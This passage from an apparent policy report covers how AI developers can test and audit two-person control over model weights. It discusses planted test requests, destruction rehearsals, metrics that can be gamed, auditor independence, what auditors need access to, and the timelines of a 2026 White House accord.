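The number of real requests also limits how many tests a company can hide among them. With 50 real copy requests a year, the airport's rate would give one or two tests a year, so 60 tests would take 40 years. If the company planted all 60 in one year, most requests would be fake. Approvers would expect tests and stay alert, so their scores would overstate how well they do when they don't expect one. Everyday access is much easier to test. At 200 requests a day, the airport's rate gives about six tests a day, or 60 in two working weeks and 300 in ten.

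### Rehearsing and reviewing rare events

A developer that destroys two models a year without a visible failure has learned almost nothing about its failure rate, as the top row of the table shows. It should rehearse instead, with spare drives full of random data and several planted errors:

- two drives with swapped labels
- a 25th drive on a shelf that should hold 24
- a missing smart card
- a destruction order with the wrong fingerprint
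- a drive that reports a successful erasure but still holds its data

One rehearsal can test five steps of the procedure. If the witness catches the errors in four of them, the team knows which instruction to rewrite. People who know they are rehearsing will probably take extra care, so a good result shows that the witness can catch these errors but is weaker evidence that they will during routine work.

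After each real destruction or copy to a new site, someone who took no part in it should review every step against the recording and the logs. With 50 copies a year, checking only 25 would miss a single bad copy half the time, while a ten-minute check of all 50 would take little more than one working day. Emergency access is rarer still and already requires a review each time.

### Measures to track

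Between tests, a security chief can watch five numbers. Each can mislead even when everyone is honest, and people can also manipulate each one.

| Measure | How it can mislead | How people can game it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Few refusals may mean that software already blocks bad requests | Refusing harmless typing errors | Report planted and real requests separately |
| Time to approve | It may include hours before anyone opened the request | Leaving the page open | Start the clock at opening, and examine the fastest tenth |
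| Open exceptions and their age | One exception may cover a single server or the whole company | Merging ten into one, or renewing them to reset the age | Count the systems covered, and date each from its first approval |
| Emergency uses | Zero may mean that people borrow logins instead | Recording an emergency as maintenance | Compare with outage records |
| Concentration of pairs | A small pool produces frequent pairs by itself | Rotating on routine requests and keeping a friendly approver for important ones | Calculate it separately for copies and key changes |

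The age of exceptions is the easiest measure to get wrong. If a manager renews an exception every month for two years, a report that counts from the last renewal will never show it as more than a month old.

Setting targets for these measures makes people more likely to game them. Buser and colleagues mention that some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores on planted images. A developer that paid approvers for a high refusal rate would get more refusals, but perhaps of the wrong requests. The measures are more useful for deciding what to investigate. If approvals suddenly get faster, the next step is to send those approvers some planted requests rather than set a minimum approval time.

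### Who should do the testing

The company's own security testers know the unusual ways into its systems, and they can test every week. But they report to the same executives as the people they test, and a bad result may embarrass their own department. Brundage and colleagues do not consider an internal audit team independent enough to credibly assure outsiders. An outside auditor is more independent but needs months to learn the systems. It makes sense for insiders to run the frequent tests while an outsider chooses some of the targets, watches a few tests and repeats others without warning.

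Outside auditors have conflicts of interest too. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to own no shares in the company and the fee not to depend on the findings. Even then, an auditor may go easy on a client to win next year's contract. In other industries, auditors commonly treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to independence. That limit may be hard to meet in AI, which has few large developers. Few people understand these systems, and many of them used to work for one of the developers or still hold its shares. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

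Testers also learn how someone could steal the weights, so no tester, from inside or outside the organization, should try to bypass the controls alone, and their access should end when the test does.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | Cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
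| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Collusion among several parties; tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

At level 1, auditors rely largely on the company's own account of how it works, which isn't enough to establish whether approvers read requests. Level 2 is the lowest level that would suit two-person control, because auditors gather most of the evidence themselves. Unannounced inspections appear only at level 4, which the paper described as infeasible in January 2026 and possibly ready by late 2027. A developer could let an auditor arrive unannounced to count the drives in one room sooner than that, since this requires no new technology.

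### What an outside auditor needs to see

Giving outsiders access has led to a leak before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recount the case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defense institute RUSI supported by Google. They rate read access to weights as a high risk for theft, and they found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to the most advanced models.

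An auditor of two-person control can avoid most of this risk, because the job hardly ever requires reading the weights. A fingerprint computed on an attested machine is enough to confirm which model a drive holds. The auditor does need:

- the complete approval log, including refused and withdrawn requests
- storage, key and door logs taken directly from the systems that produce them
- the lists of copies, exceptions and emergency uses
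- the code and settings that enforce the rule
- private interviews with approvers, and entry to the server rooms under escort

The auditor has to choose the sample, because a company that picks which 20 approvals to show can hide any number of bad ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor assume the worst about whatever it withheld, as financial auditors may do.

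These records are sensitive as well, since a thief could use a list of open exceptions to decide where to start. The auditor can work on the company's premises, on a company device that cannot export files, with a login that expires automatically. Hurel and colleagues also recommend logging and reviewing each session. But Brundage and colleagues want to prevent the company from watching the auditor's tests, because it could then prepare for the next ones. One solution is for a third party to hold the session logs under seal. The company could open them only if it suspected a leak and the third party agreed.

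The audit report is also a risk, because Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation results as highly prone to accidental exposure. The board should get the full report, while the public version can leave out the routes that got past the controls until the company has closed them. The public version should still include the period, the actions covered, the number of tests and failures, the number of open exceptions, and anything the company refused to show. Readers could not apply the arithmetic above if the report said only that the controls "operated effectively".

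### The auditors due by the end of 2026

The six signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, but those auditors may never examine a request for weights, because the accord's controls concern how models behave. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord names no auditors, sets no detailed standard for what they must test, and carries no penalties.

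The dates also limit what the first reports can contain. According to CNA, the companies will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, the same day their minimum standards for internal controls are due. An auditor who starts on December 31 would have one month and no finished standards to test against. The auditor could confirm that a control exists and perhaps review its design, but could not show that it worked over a period.

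A company that wants more can write it into the auditor's contract now. The contract could add two-person control of weights to the audit's scope and allow unannounced visits. It could set the number of planted requests before testing starts and require the auditor to publish how many the approvers missed. The auditor would need most of 2027 to produce the first useful figures.
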